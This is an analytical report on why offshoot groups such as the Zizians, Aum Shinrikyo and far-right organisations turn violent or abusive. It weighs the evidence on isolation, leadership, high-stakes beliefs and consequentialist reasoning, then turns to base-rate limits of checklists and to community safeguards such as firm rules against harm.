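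Most of the Italian underground groups soon collapsed. *Leaving Clandestinity?* (Della Porta, 2013) gives dates for twelve. The Red Brigades lasted more than a decade and Front Line seven years, but the other ten lasted three years at most. One of those ten, Armed Proletarians for Communism, still killed four people in 1978 and 1979.

Rationalist groups have become isolated in less dramatic ways. Several people told Brennan that the main sign that someone had joined the Zizians was that they vanished from the internet for a few months. Outsiders can make the isolation worse without meaning to. Members of Leverage found they had to defend or apologise for their employer at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer.

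Total commitment comes next. In *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool*, Lalich (2004) describes four influences on a devoted member: an emotional bond with the leader, a belief system that explains everything, formal rules, and everyday pressure from other members. Together they form a "self-sealing system", in which every event seems to confirm what the group already believes. Members still make choices, but these are "bounded" because members can no longer imagine a life outside the group. Lalich's main example is Heaven's Gate, whose two leaders originally taught that followers would board a spacecraft alive. When one of them died of cancer in 1985, the survivor kept the belief but began to teach that followers might have to leave their bodies behind.

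Lalich developed the theory from two groups, Heaven's Gate and the Democratic Workers Party. The second fits it less well, since its members eventually turned against their leader. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes leaving high-demand groups as frequent and normal. Some members leave when they witness abuse or are ordered to do something they find immoral, and others drift away over years. Even Heaven's Gate lost most of its members long before the suicides. People who stay in such groups may have no money, job or friends outside, or may find it too humiliating to admit a mistake.

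A group can also become more dangerous when its leader's authority is slipping. Charismatic leaders are common in religious and secular organisations, and all of them face four problems. They have to keep up their image, stop followers from identifying with them too closely, turn personal authority into rules and offices as the group grows, and keep producing new successes. In *Crises of Charismatic Legitimacy and Violent Behavior in New Religious Movements*, the sociologist Dawson (2009) thinks the danger comes from mishandling these problems, and he objects to the popular picture of "manipulative and mad" leaders. Violence becomes more likely when a leader responds by trying to dominate followers even more. Walliss also links such crises of authority to violence in apocalyptic groups.

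A man who had helped fake apparitions at the Solar Temple's ceremonies told other members that they were fake. In 1994, members murdered him, his wife and their baby, days before the first mass deaths. Other groups stop at this point by removing the leader, as did the Democratic Workers Party and the Workers Revolutionary Party, neither of which killed anyone.

The last step is a confrontation with outsiders. Bromley and Melton summarise Bromley's theory that a group and its opponents first see each other as troublesome, then as dangerous and finally as subversive, until one side decides it must settle the matter for good. Either side can compromise or retreat at any stage, but secrecy and the loss of go-betweens make this harder. The sociologist Thomas Robbins looks for dangers inside the group, which he considers more volatile if its members have taken risks or done irreversible things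 together, and if it has stopped recruiting, which cuts it off from criticism.

Some groups have turned back even at this stage. In 1985 federal agents besieged the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, an armed white supremacist group in Arkansas, and it surrendered after negotiations. Stuart Wright, another contributor to Bromley and Melton's book, thinks go-betweens explain why conflicts between new religions and the state are common but seldom violent. They can restrain officials and convince the group that it has legal ways to defend itself. Cimino (2002) reports in *Violence and new religions* that Bromley has urged researchers to pay more attention to cases that stopped short of violence. Such cases would help show which steps matter most.

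Nobody knows what share of groups stops at each step. If half stopped at each one, one group in 64 would complete all six, and a group that had completed three would have a one-in-eight chance of completing the rest. Members who recognise their own group in two or three of the steps therefore have reason to be careful, but not to assume that somebody will be killed.

### Waco and Aum Shinrikyo

The Branch Davidians and Aum Shinrikyo both expected an apocalypse and followed a leader who claimed unique religious insight. Outside pressure contributed much more to the deaths at Waco than to Aum's murders.

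In 1987 the Davidians' leader, David Koresh, and seven followers had a gunfight with a rival for control of the community. Local deputies arrested Koresh and his followers without a struggle, and they stood trial. In February 1993, federal agents chose to storm the Davidians' building. The sociologist John Hall, whose chapter Bromley and Melton summarise, traces that decision partly to an alliance of former members, relatives, journalists and officials who had come to fear another Jonestown. The expectation of mass suicide influenced the agents' choice of tactics. To the Davidians, the raid looked like the attack that Koresh had prophesied.

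During the 51-day siege that followed, 35 people came out. In the last week, Koresh promised to surrender once he finished writing about the Book of Revelation. The FBI doubted him and moved in with tear gas five days later. A government inquiry concluded that Davidians had lit the fire in which most of them died, so outside pressure wasn't the only cause. Outside pressure also can't explain why Koresh stockpiled weapons or took underage girls as wives.

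Aum began as a small yoga class in Tokyo in 1984. Four years later a follower died during ascetic training, and the leaders hid the death. In early 1989 they ordered the murder of a member who knew about the death and wanted to leave. The main campaign against Aum by newspapers and members' families began only later that year. In November members killed a lawyer who represented the families, along with his wife and baby son.

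In his chapter on Aum in Bromley and Melton's book, Ian Reader emphasises the leader's personality, the harsh ascetic practices and the group's rejection of the world. Violence began inside the group and led to more violence. Aum's leader taught that killing people could benefit their souls, which gave followers a religious reason to obey. He also persuaded them that a vast conspiracy was persecuting them, and real opposition to the group made this easier to believe. The police were wary of interfering with a registered religion and left Aum largely alone until 1995. Aum attacked the Tokyo subway two days before the police planned to raid the group. So even in Aum's case, the prospect of a confrontation helped to trigger the worst attack, but the first murder had happened six years earlier.

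The two cases support opposite advice. Patience might well have saved lives at Waco, but an early and thorough investigation of Aum might have prevented most of its murders. Officials who had learned only from Waco would probably have left Aum alone for too long.

### When everything seems to be at stake

A belief that everything is at stake could make a group more dangerous at any of these steps. The simplest argument for this goes as follows. A catastrophe would kill everyone, a particular act would make it slightly less likely, and the right act is the one with the best expected result. The act would then be right even if it killed somebody. Suppose that a murder lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the expected saving would be:

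8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives

Counting everyone who might be born later would make the figure far larger. Someone could justify almost any crime this way, because so many lives are at stake that even a tiny reduction in the risk would outweigh the victims.

High-stakes beliefs can also do harm when nobody is considering murder. Some people told Brennan about rationalists who desperately wanted to help prevent extinction but lacked the skills, and who joined any project that would take them. Leaving such a group can feel like abandoning humanity. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians said that beliefs of this kind make small things seem very big, and big things seem about the same size as small ones. Someone who treats an argument over chores as a moral emergency may find it hard to recognize a real emergency.

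Scholars of religion have studied similar beliefs for much longer. Catherine Wessinger, a historian, uses "millennial" for groups that expect an imminent collective salvation, often after a catastrophe. Wessinger, in *Millennialism, Persecution, and Violence*, divides those involved in violence into three types:

- Assaulted groups, which outsiders attack because they fear or misunderstand them.
- Fragile groups, which start violence to preserve a religious goal that seems to be slipping away. *How the Millennium Comes Violently* attributes their violence to internal weaknesses combined with opposition from the surrounding culture.
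- Revolutionary groups, whose ideology approves of violence.

Wessinger classes the Branch Davidians as assaulted. A group can belong to more than one type, and Aum arguably fits both of the others. Only revolutionary groups have a belief that calls for violence, and *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (Wessinger, 2024) considers them potentially the most violent. Wessinger says that many millennial movements do no harm, but her three types can't show how many because they cover only groups involved in violence.

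Some large movements have expected the end of the world and stayed peaceful. The Baptist preacher William Miller and his associates taught that Christ would return on 22 October 1844, and tens of thousands of Americans believed them. When nothing happened, most went back to their old lives or joined other churches. Others founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

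Jehovah's Witnesses are even stronger evidence against the idea that high stakes lead to violence. They expected the world's final crisis in 1914, and many expected it again in 1925 and 1975. Nazi Germany imprisoned thousands of them and executed more than 200 for refusing to serve in the army. Despite this persecution and their intense commitment, they didn't take up arms. They teach that God will destroy the wicked and that believers must not fight in wars. Their refusal to fight doesn't mean they are free of abuse. An Australian royal commission found that the church there had files on 1,006 members accused of sexually abusing children and had reported none of them to the police.

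These examples show that high-stakes beliefs alone don't make a group violent, though they may still contribute. Robbins, in *Sources of Volatility in Religious Movements* (2009), suggests that apocalyptic beliefs, charismatic leaders and near-total control of members' lives may be necessary but not sufficient for the most spectacular violence. Many peaceful groups have the same features, sometimes in the same combinations.

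Working out how much the beliefs add would require counting the peaceful groups that held them, which nobody appears to have done. The five violent groups in the rough count of 1,000 new American religions all seem to have expected some great upheaval. If 200 of the 1,000 groups expected one, 2.5 per cent of those groups turned violent. If 800 did, the figure is 0.6 per cent, hardly more than the 0.5 per cent for new religions in general.

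What believers think they have to do probably matters more than how bad they expect the catastrophe to be. Jehovah's Witnesses can leave the outcome to God, whereas people who fear extinction from AI usually believe that humans must prevent it. Campaigners against nuclear weapons in the 1980s are a closer comparison to the people worried about AI, because they also thought that survival depended on human action, and they produced very little violence. But an offshoot may not keep to its parent movement's peaceful teaching. The Branch Davidians, for example, came out of the peaceful Adventist tradition through an earlier splinter group.

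### Did the Zizians' beliefs cause the violence?

Most of the people Brennan interviewed insisted that beliefs were the core reason their groups went wrong, and that isolation only made things worse. Brennan likewise attributes the violence the Zizians are accused of to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of rational choice. Under this version, people should always escalate when threatened.

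People have little reason to threaten someone they know will fight back whatever the consequences. Suppose someone loses 10 units by giving in to a threat and 100 by fighting. Without a commitment to fight, they have a 50 per cent chance of being threatened, so their expected loss is 5. If the commitment reduces that chance to 2 per cent, their expected loss falls to 2. But if the other side doesn't know about the commitment, as is usually the case with landlords and police officers, the chance stays at 50 per cent and the expected loss rises to 50. Many decision theorists also recommend refusing to pay blackmailers in order to deter blackmail, but that doesn't require attacking them.

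Brennan's best evidence is that members argued for the theory seriously and coherently for years before anyone used a weapon. Brennan also points out that the group's leader had hardly any opportunity to coerce the man accused of killing Curtis Lind. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the woman accused in the Vermont case could have influenced him instead, and no court has found him guilty.

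Many scholars of abusive groups would instead say that threats, lack of sleep, isolation and manipulation control what members do, and that doctrine mostly supplies excuses. CREST takes the more moderate position that beliefs can justify extreme acts without leading to them, and that behaviour, including how people express their ideas, is a better guide to danger than ideology. Researchers on Islamist violence have a similar dispute, which Larsen describes as a deadlock between those who blame social conditions and those who blame particular interpretations of Islam.

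Brennan accepts that isolation probably made the Zizians' theory seem more plausible, and that their attempts to put one half of the brain to sleep at a time probably impaired their reasoning. Brennan also calls any account of the group's inner workings speculative. The interviewees may be too quick to explain behaviour by ideas, because they come from a community that admires people for taking ideas seriously. Scholars who have spent their careers studying coercion may give ideas too little weight.

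Dated messages and the choice of targets could help decide between the two explanations. The messages would show whether members adopted the rule about escalation before they became isolated or only after a violent act, to excuse it. If the rule caused the violence, members should have attacked people they saw as threats, even when fighting back was plainly bad for the group and its leader. If the leader's control caused it, the attacks should have served her interests or followed her orders, and the official reasons should have changed to suit them. The 2022 attack on Lind, who was in a dispute with tenants from the group, fits the rule. The deaths of the Zajkos in Pennsylvania have no obvious connection to the rule, if the group was involved at all.

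The most useful comparison would separate belief from isolation. Researchers could look for people who accepted a violent group's theory but lived among friends who disagreed, and for groups that were just as isolated but had no such theory. The believers should be more violent if belief was the main cause, and the isolated groups if coercion was. If violence appeared only when belief and isolation were both present, each explanation would be partly right.

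The first set may include too few people to study, but the arrests offer a rough substitute. Members have been held in several states, mostly apart from one another. If they stop defending the rule as the group's influence wears off, that would support the coercion view, though their lawyers will presumably advise them to say as little as possible until their trials are over. For now, the evidence best fits the view that members both believed they should escalate and had cut themselves off from almost anyone who might have talked them out of it.

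### Consequentialism and firm rules

Several of the people Brennan interviewed also blamed consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. The leader of Black Lotus convinced some people that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. On that assumption, any amount of their time, money or emotional effort would be justified if it cured him. This is the argument about extinction on a smaller scale, with one man's future achievements replacing humanity's survival.

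Most consequentialists would reject both arguments on consequentialist grounds. The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare argued in 1981 that people should normally follow simple moral rules, because they rarely have the time, knowledge or impartiality to calculate well. Yudkowsky made a related argument to rationalists in 2008. He thought evolution had made people good at finding noble reasons for selfish acts, so anyone who finds a persuasive case for murder should suspect their own reasoning. Brennan recommends that the community talk more about Yudkowsky's "ethical injunctions", meaning things people should refuse to do even when they have a really good argument for them.

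An example with a low base rate shows why this makes sense. Suppose that murder would prevent a catastrophe in one of every 10,000 situations where somebody considers it, and that people judge such situations correctly 99 per cent of the time. In 10,000 situations, they would approve of about 101 murders, only about one of which would prevent a catastrophe. Even people with such good judgement would therefore be wrong about 99 per cent of the time when they concluded that a murder was justified.

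A calculation that one success is worth a hundred mistakes if it saves billions of people can't justify murder, because the mistakes may harm more than their victims. A murder could also discredit the people working to prevent the catastrophe, or start a cycle of retaliation that makes the catastrophe more likely. Suppose a murder has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected saving falls from 8,000 lives to 160. If the two chances are swapped, the murder causes 160 deaths on average, in addition to the victim's. Nobody can estimate the effects of a murder to within two percentage points.

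Critics of consequentialism reply that a clever argument can persuade someone to break a rule they adopted for its good results. Another utilitarian, J. J. C. Smart, mocked keeping a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good as "rule worship". Someone who agrees with Smart might abandon the ban on killing in just the situation it was meant for. In theory, people who think murder is wrong whatever its results don't have this problem, but members of every moral tradition have talked themselves into killing. Aum's leaders did so with a doctrine about souls.

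A firm rule protects people only if it forbids harm. The policy Brennan attributes to the Zizians was also a firm rule, but it required them to escalate even when they could expect better results from backing down.

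## Testing which structural features predict less harm

A movement has little control over what its offshoots believe, but it may be able to influence who runs them, where members live and how easily they can leave. Most claims about which arrangements are dangerous come from studies that looked only at harmful groups, so they have the same weakness as Pape's study of suicide attacks.

A researcher who studies only violent groups can't tell whether charismatic leaders predict violence, because that also depends on how many peaceful groups have them. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 groups turn violent, and that nine of the ten have a charismatic leader. If 891 of the 990 peaceful groups also have one, then 1 per cent of groups turn violent whether or not they have such a leader. If only 99 of the peaceful groups have one, then 8.3 per cent of groups with such a leader turn violent, compared with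 0.1 per cent of groups without.

Few researchers have compared harmful groups with harmless ones, and the comparisons that exist measure violence rather than abuse.

### Violent and peaceful far-right groups

*The Organizational Dynamics of Far-Right Hate Groups in the United States* (Chermak, Freilich and Suttmoeller, 2011) is the most detailed comparison. The researchers used the yearly lists of hate groups published by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation. These lists included more than 6,000 groups between 1990 and 2008. The researchers kept the groups that had lasted at least three years in a row, picked about half at random, and searched court records, news reports and websites for information on these 275 groups.

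A group counted as violent if the police had arrested at least one member for committing or planning an ideologically motivated violent crime. This is a low threshold, because it includes crimes that members committed or planned on their own initiative. Twenty-one per cent of the groups were violent. Nine per cent were linked to six or more violent crimes, which Chermak and colleagues call extreme violence.

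They tested about two dozen features in related sets, then put the ones that predicted violence into a single model. The model estimates how much each feature changes the odds of violence when the others stay the same. A group with a 20 per cent chance of being violent has odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.4 raises its chance to 52 per cent. The table gives their main results as multipliers of this kind. A number below 1 means lower odds of violence, and "unclear" marks results that could easily be due to chance.

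| Feature of the group | Odds of any violence multiplied by | Odds of extreme violence multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of existence | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| At least 200 members | 1.7 (unclear) | 7.0 |
| Charismatic leader | 4.4 | Not in the final model |
| Uses or advocates "leaderless resistance" | 10.7 | 73 |
| Conflict with another hate group | 2.2 (unclear) | 6.0 |
| Friendly links to other hate groups | 1.3 (unclear) | 2.0 (unclear) |
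| Publishes ideological literature | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Leaderless resistance means that individuals or tiny cells commit violence without orders from anyone, so it is hardly surprising that groups advocating it had violent members. Only about seven of the 275 groups advocated it, so the multiplier of 73 is too unstable to take literally. About 26 groups committed extreme violence, and the final model for them has 12 variables. That is roughly two such groups per variable, whereas statisticians often recommend at least ten.

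The coding may also exaggerate some effects. Chermak and colleagues recorded a leader as charismatic if a published source described him that way, and they assumed that sources would mention it if a group was large. Journalists write more about violent groups, so a peaceful group with an equally charismatic leader could easily have been recorded as lacking one. Groups in the Northeast also had 4.7 times the odds of violence of groups in the South. Chermak and colleagues could not explain this difference, which was as large as the effect of a charismatic leader.

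Their text lists only four significant predictors of any violence in the final model. It omits age and charismatic leadership, which their table also marks as significant. The journal version, Chermak, Freilich and Suttmoeller (2013), includes both.

### Who is in charge

Evidence for the common view that concentrated authority is dangerous is mixed. The result for charismatic leaders seems to support it, but a later study, *Organizational-Level Characteristics in Right-Wing Extremist Groups in the United States Over Time* (Asal, Chermak and colleagues, 2016), found more violence in groups with weak or decentralised leadership, and also in groups with a strong ruling council. The study recorded each group's features separately for every year it existed, and allowed for whether the group had been violent the year before. This design is better than using a single record per group, which can't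 show whether a feature came before or after the violence.

Both results could be right, because a charismatic leader may have no formal control over the people he inspires. Groups that advocate leaderless resistance are an extreme case, since their leaders encourage violence and deliberately leave followers to plan it.

Among groups that are already violent, central control seems to affect how many people they hurt and whom. Heger, Jung and Wong (2012), in *Organizing for Resistance*, analysed more than 19,000 attacks between 1970 and 2010 and found that hierarchical groups killed and injured more people per attack. They argue that a hierarchy can give clear orders, punish members who ignore them and let units specialise. They inferred hierarchy from each group's bases and nonviolent activities because they had no direct measure for so many groups. But *Explaining Terrorism* (2015) presents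 evidence that militant groups without centralised leadership are more likely to attack civilians. When drone strikes in Afghanistan and Pakistan weakened groups' leaders, the groups chose their targets much less carefully. The suggested reason is that low-ranking members have more to gain from attacking civilians than their leaders do.

None of this shows that spreading authority more widely would keep a peaceful group peaceful. A strong leader can restrain followers or direct them to kill, so the effect of spreading authority presumably depends on what the leader wants.

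### Age, size and rivals

Older groups were more often violent, but they had also had more time for a member to be arrested. If all 275 groups in the sample had faced the same risk each year, about 2.2 per cent, then 10 per cent of five-year-old groups and 28 per cent of fifteen-year-old groups would have been violent at some point. Ten more years would then have multiplied the odds of violence by 3.4, but the actual multiplier was 2.2. The result for any violence therefore gives no reason to think that groups become more dangerous as they age.

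Larger groups are also more likely to be classed as violent even when their members are no more violent. If each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of committing a violent crime, a group of 20 has a 2 per cent chance of being classed as violent and a group of 200 has an 18 per cent chance. Asal, Chermak and colleagues also found more violence in large groups, but counting by year doesn't correct for size, because a large group still has more potential offenders every year. A fair test would compare violent crimes per member, but few of these groups leave reliable membership figures.

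Groups in conflict with another hate group had six times the odds of extreme violence. Feuds may harden members, but violent groups also make enemies, so the violence may have come first. The findings on alliances are mixed. Chermak and colleagues found that groups with friendly links to other hate groups were more violent, but the difference was no longer significant once they controlled for other features. In the year-by-year study, groups with several alliances were more likely to be violent.

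Both studies looked at links to other extremists, who could supply encouragement and recruits. Neither tested whether a group is safer if its members keep their friends in a peaceful parent movement, such as a rationalist or activist community.

### Isolation, shared homes and the cost of leaving

The only statistical comparison for isolation is in *Triggers of Violence in New Religious Movements* (Taylor and Struve, 2012), a master's thesis by two US Air Force officers at the Naval Postgraduate School. Taylor and Struve took 52 movements, eight of which had been violent, from two university databases and scored each from 0 to 5 on ten attributes. The violent movements averaged 3.6 for isolation and the others 0.75. For strict rules and high commitment, the averages were 3.9 and 0.9.

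These gaps are large, but Taylor and Struve call the subjectivity of their scoring the biggest limitation of their work. When they scored the movements, they already knew which had been violent. They also set the scale by comparing four movements, three of which were Aum Shinrikyo, Peoples Temple and the Branch Davidians. All three received a 5 for isolation and for commitment, so the scale partly measures how closely a movement resembles them. The other five violent movements average 2.8 for isolation and 3.2 for commitment, still well above the peaceful ones. The five average only 2.0 for the leader's absolute authority, compared with 1.2 for the peaceful movements.

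The attribute "dramatic denouements" should not be on the list. Taylor and Struve define it as acting out violently when pressure reaches a climax, which is the outcome they wanted to predict. They also class Synanon as nonviolent, although two of its members tried to kill a lawyer.

The thesis gives the highest isolation scores to movements whose members lived together in special communities. This is the closest these studies come to testing shared housing, but the scores don't separate people who share a house in a city from people who live in a remote compound. None of the studies tested whether it matters if members work for the group. The case for worrying about shared homes and jobs comes from groups such as the Sullivan Institute and Leverage Research, whose members could lose their housing, friends and therapist at once if they left.

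Economists have a theory of why groups whose members would lose a lot by leaving might be unusually capable of violence. A secret operation can fail if a single participant informs on the rest. The chance that ten people all stay loyal is 35 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, and 90 per cent if each has a 99 per cent chance. Berman and Laitin (2008), in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods*, argue that religious groups that demand sacrifices are good at producing loyalty. Years of full-time religious study, for example, deter people with good prospects elsewhere and leave those who stay with fewer ways to earn a living. If the group also provides schools, health care and welfare, members have a great deal to lose by betraying it.

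Berman and Laitin tested the theory on international terrorist attacks in Israel and Lebanon from 1968 to 2006. Hamas and Hezbollah, which supply social services, killed an average of 5.4 people per attack over 160 attacks. Groups that didn't supply services killed an average of 2.3 over 228 attacks. Palestinian Islamic Jihad is the most informative comparison because it shares Hamas's theology but doesn't supply social services, and its attacks killed about half as many people as Hamas's. Berman and Laitin reject size as an explanation because Fatah was larger than Hamas but less deadly.

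However, the comparison effectively rests on six named groups, regardless of how many attacks they made. Even if services had no effect, there would be a 1 in 15 chance that the two groups providing them were also the two deadliest. All six were already violent, so the comparison doesn't test whether services or sacrifices lead a peaceful group to take up arms. Economists first developed the theory to explain strict but peaceful sects, and Berman and Laitin mention the Hutterites and Mennonites, who give one another a lot of practical help. A group seems to become more cohesive when its members have much to lose by leaving, whether it is violent or peaceful.

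Findings from studies that include peaceful organisations differ on how strongly social services are linked to violence. *The Foreign Policy Essay*, by Asal, Legault and colleagues, summarises their research on 104 ethnic organisations from the Minorities at Risk project's list for the Middle East and North Africa. Organisations that supplied services were 15 per cent more likely to rely on violence alone. But *Why Do Some Organizations Kill While Others Do Not*, by Asal, Pate and Schulzke (2014), used another data set of violent and nonviolent Middle Eastern organisations and concluded that services mattered less than earlier writers had thought.

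### Public activity and the inclusion of women

Publishing newsletters or pamphlets is the only feature that was associated with significantly less violence in both of Chermak and colleagues' final models. Groups that published had about 70 per cent lower odds of any violence. Chermak and colleagues suggest that publishing attracts attention, which makes violence riskier. Groups may also publish because they have already decided to rely on persuasion, in which case getting a violent group to publish would not make it less violent.

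Chermak and colleagues found less reassuring results for other public activity. Groups that handed out leaflets had about 2.4 times the odds of violence, as did groups that recruited at protests, but neither effect could be distinguished from chance once the model included other features. Among urban groups, however, those that recruited at protests had almost ten times the odds of violence, while those that recruited online had 80 per cent lower odds. Some of these results are probably due to chance, because the study tested many features on few violent groups.

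The evidence on including women is more consistent. Asal, Legault and colleagues found that organisations whose ideology called for including women were 19 per cent less likely to use violence and 19 per cent more likely to protest. The full study, *Gender Ideologies and Forms of Contentious Mobilization in the Middle East* (2013), also found them less likely to mix protest with violence. Asal, Pate and Schulzke found more violence from organisations that wanted to exclude women from public life.

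Left-wing politics is unlikely to explain the result, because the left-wing organisations among the 104 studied were 11 per cent more likely to rely on violence alone. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the essay does not specify whether 19 per cent is a relative change or a change in percentage points. If 20 per cent of comparable organisations used violence, a relative fall of 19 per cent would reduce the share to about 16 per cent, and a fall of 19 percentage points to 1 per cent.

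Asal, Legault and colleagues also measured only what each organisation professed, and they point out that many organisations don't act on what they profess. They didn't test practices such as appointing more women to a community's board. Governments also repressed many of the organisations they studied, and repression had a bigger effect than any ideology. Among organisations that took part in politics at all, those that a government actively repressed were 28 per cent more likely to use violence.

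### The evidence for each feature

The table separates what researchers found by comparing groups from what people have inferred from individual cases.

| Feature | Statistical findings on violence | Strength | Conjecture from cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated authority | More violence with charismatic leaders, but also with weak leadership or ruling councils; deadlier attacks by hierarchies | Weak; findings conflict | A leader whom nobody can overrule can exploit members for years |
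| Age | More violence in older groups | Moderate, but extra time could explain it | Abuse can stay hidden for decades |
| Size | More violence in larger groups | Moderate, but extra members could explain it | Small groups have fewer potential witnesses |
| Isolation | Much higher scores for violent new religions | Weak; subjective scores | Nobody outside notices harm or challenges strange ideas |
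| Shared housing | Not tested separately from isolation | None | People who leave lose their home |
| Shared employment | Not tested | None | People who leave lose their income |
| High cost of leaving | Higher commitment scores for violent new religions; deadlier attacks by groups that supply services | Weak; subjective scores, and only two groups supplying services | Members put up with abuse and keep quiet about it |
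| Conflict with rival groups | More extreme violence | Moderate; cause and effect unclear | Feuds make members feel under siege |
| Alliances with extremist groups | More violence in one study, no clear effect in another | Weak; findings conflict | Allies encourage one another |
| Public activity | Less violence among groups that publish; mixed results for protests and leaflets | Moderate for publishing, weak for the rest | Goals in the outside world keep members from dwelling on one another, as Brennan suggests |
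| Inclusion of women | Less violence | Moderate; one region, and stated ideology only | Women in senior positions may hear complaints that men don't |

Every statistical finding in the table is about violence, and the same features may not predict abuse. A leader who exploits followers has good reason to avoid violence, because it attracts police attention. Two groups with reported abuse also had features associated with less violence. The Workers Revolutionary Party published a daily newspaper, and women founded and led the Democratic Workers Party. These cases suggest that neither publishing nor including women is enough to prevent abuse, though two cases can't show that these features have no effect on it.

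### Why a good checklist would mostly flag harmless groups

Suppose that researchers turned the best of these features into a checklist that caught 80 per cent of the groups that would become violent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the rest. That would be an impressive tool. If 1 per cent of groups turn violent, then among 10,000 groups:

violent groups flagged = 100 × 0.8 = 80

harmless groups flagged = 9,900 × 0.1 = 990

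share of flagged groups that are dangerous = 80 ÷ (80 + 990) = 7.5 per cent

More than 12 of every 13 groups the checklist flagged would be harmless, and it would still miss 20 violent ones. In a community with 100 small groups, it would flag about 11, and most likely at least ten of them would never hurt anyone. For half of the flagged groups to be dangerous, researchers would have to cut the share of harmless groups flagged from 10 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

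The result depends heavily on how common the harm is. The table applies the same checklist to different rates.

| Share of groups that are harmful | Share of flagged groups that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (the rough rate of violence for new American religions) | 3.9% |
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 10% (a hypothetical rate of abuse) | 47% |
| 21% (violence in the far-right sample) | 68% |

Taylor and Struve did not account for how rare violence is among new religions. They used software to group 52 movements by similarity, tried several cut-offs, and found one that put all eight violent movements in a cluster with seven of the 44 peaceful ones (16 per cent). They concluded that a new movement resembling this cluster would have about a 50 per cent chance of violence. But 15 per cent of the movements in their sample were violent, which is far above any plausible rate for new religions in general. If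 0.5 per cent of new religions turn violent, only about 3 per cent of the movements their method flagged would do so. Even that estimate is optimistic, because they chose the cut-off after seeing which movements it would include in the cluster.

Many scholars who know these groups best doubt that lists of traits can predict violence. In *Sources of Volatility in Religious Movements*, Robbins writes that some factors behind violence are easy to list, but that no one can use such lists to predict which groups will commit mass suicide or murder, or fight the authorities. Taylor and Struve report that Bromley and Melton recommend trying to understand new religions better and avoiding mathematical methods. Taylor and Struve themselves advise officials to study each movement individually. They add that confronting a movement because it scores highly could provoke the violence officials want to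 prevent.

A checklist can still help people decide which groups to investigate further. In the example with 10,000 groups, about 7.5 per cent of flagged groups are dangerous, compared with about 0.2 per cent of the rest, which makes a flagged group about 33 times as likely to be dangerous. If investigators then applied an equally accurate second test to the 1,070 flagged groups, 64 dangerous and 99 harmless ones would remain, so 39 per cent would be dangerous. This works only if the second test relies on different information. Another list of structural features would tend to make the same mistakes, whereas interviews with former members might reveal threats or injuries that no such list could.

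Checklists may be more useful for abuse than for violence, because abuse is probably more common and so a smaller share of the alarms would be false. Researchers would first have to test the checklists on abusive and harmless groups chosen without regard to reputation, which has not been done for the existing ones.

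## Choosing safeguards for a community

When an offshoot of a loose movement seems to be going wrong, organisers, funders and friends can only choose whom they invite, pay, help, warn and keep talking to. Nobody has the authority to close the group or dismiss its leader. Research on how radical groups restrain their own members is a useful starting point, because many of those groups also lacked an effective chain of command.

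### How radical groups restrain themselves

Few groups commit as much violence as they could. In *The internal brakes on violent escalation*, Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2019) looked for the "internal brakes" that hold groups back, meaning anything members do to stop one another from adopting more violent tactics. They studied three very different British cases: jihadists in the 2000s and 2010s, the extreme right in the 1990s, and the animal liberation movement from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. They found 20 kinds of brake and sorted them into five types.

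| Type of brake | What members argue or do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Violence will fail, provoke repression or lose supporters | Veterans of Algeria's civil war warned other jihadists that excessive violence would cost them public support |
| Moral | Violence is wrong, or wrong against certain people | Al-Qaeda's leaders listed people whom fighters should not attack except under stated conditions |
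| Self-image ("ego maintenance") | "We aren't that sort of group" | Animal liberationists compared their campaigns with those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King |
| Softer boundaries ("outgroup definition") | Opponents differ from one another, and some may become allies | Some far-right activists distinguished left-wing militants from people selling left-wing newspapers |
| Organisational | The group builds skills, habits and meeting places that favour restraint | Moderates used a magazine founded by radical animal liberationists to criticise violent tactics |

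Groups' internal brakes on violence often failed. *How the “Internal Brakes” on Violent Escalation Work and Fail* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2021), a follow-up study, reports that it was easy to find rules limiting violence but hard to find examples of anyone enforcing them. Many rules also allowed violence under conditions that the leaders said did not yet exist. Al-Muhajiroun, a British Islamist network, had avoided direct association with terrorism, partly to protect its freedom to preach. When Islamic State declared a caliphate in 2014, members decided that the conditions had changed and publicly embraced the caliphate.

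Outsiders can also weaken a movement's safeguards. In the early 1980s some animal liberationists replaced secret break-ins with mass daytime laboratory invasions, which did less damage. After mass arrests and heavy sentences, they went back to working in secret.

Other brakes appear to have worked. An arson attack on a pub endangered lives, so the Animal Liberation Front's supporters' group refused the arsonists the money it usually gave activists awaiting trial. No similar attack followed. After explosions in Bristol in 1989 and 1990, movement magazines received many angry letters, and nobody used that kind of device again. Such attacks were so rare, however, that they might have stopped anyway. Busher and colleagues also note that nobody repeated the 1999 London nail bombings after far-right groups condemned them. But the bomber had acted alone and was in prison, so the condemnation may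 have made no difference.

Busher and colleagues set out to describe brakes, not to measure how well they work. *Pulling the Brakes on Political Violence* (Dowling, 2024) later applied their typology to the Provisional IRA. This suggests that the categories are useful elsewhere, but it doesn't show which brakes are effective. Frequent arguments against violence can be a bad sign, because they may mean that other members are arguing for it.

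Nobody appears to have compared communities that have a safeguard with similar ones that lack it, so the evidence for every safeguard comes from individual cases or from research on other kinds of groups.

### Firm rules against harm

The easiest safeguard to adopt is a public rule that members must not injure, threaten or coerce anyone, however good their argument. The failures in the British cases suggest that the rule should have as few conditions as possible. Allowing violence "as a last resort" makes it easier for members to argue that they have no other option left. Any exception for self-defence should cover only an immediate physical attack, so that nobody can use it to justify violence over a lawsuit or an eviction notice.

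Organisers can also teach the reasons behind the rule. Brennan advises people to trust a chain of reasoning less as it gets longer and more abstract, especially if it concludes that hurting somebody is acceptable or that nothing else matters. If an argument needs eight independent steps and each is 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all eight are right is only 43 per cent.

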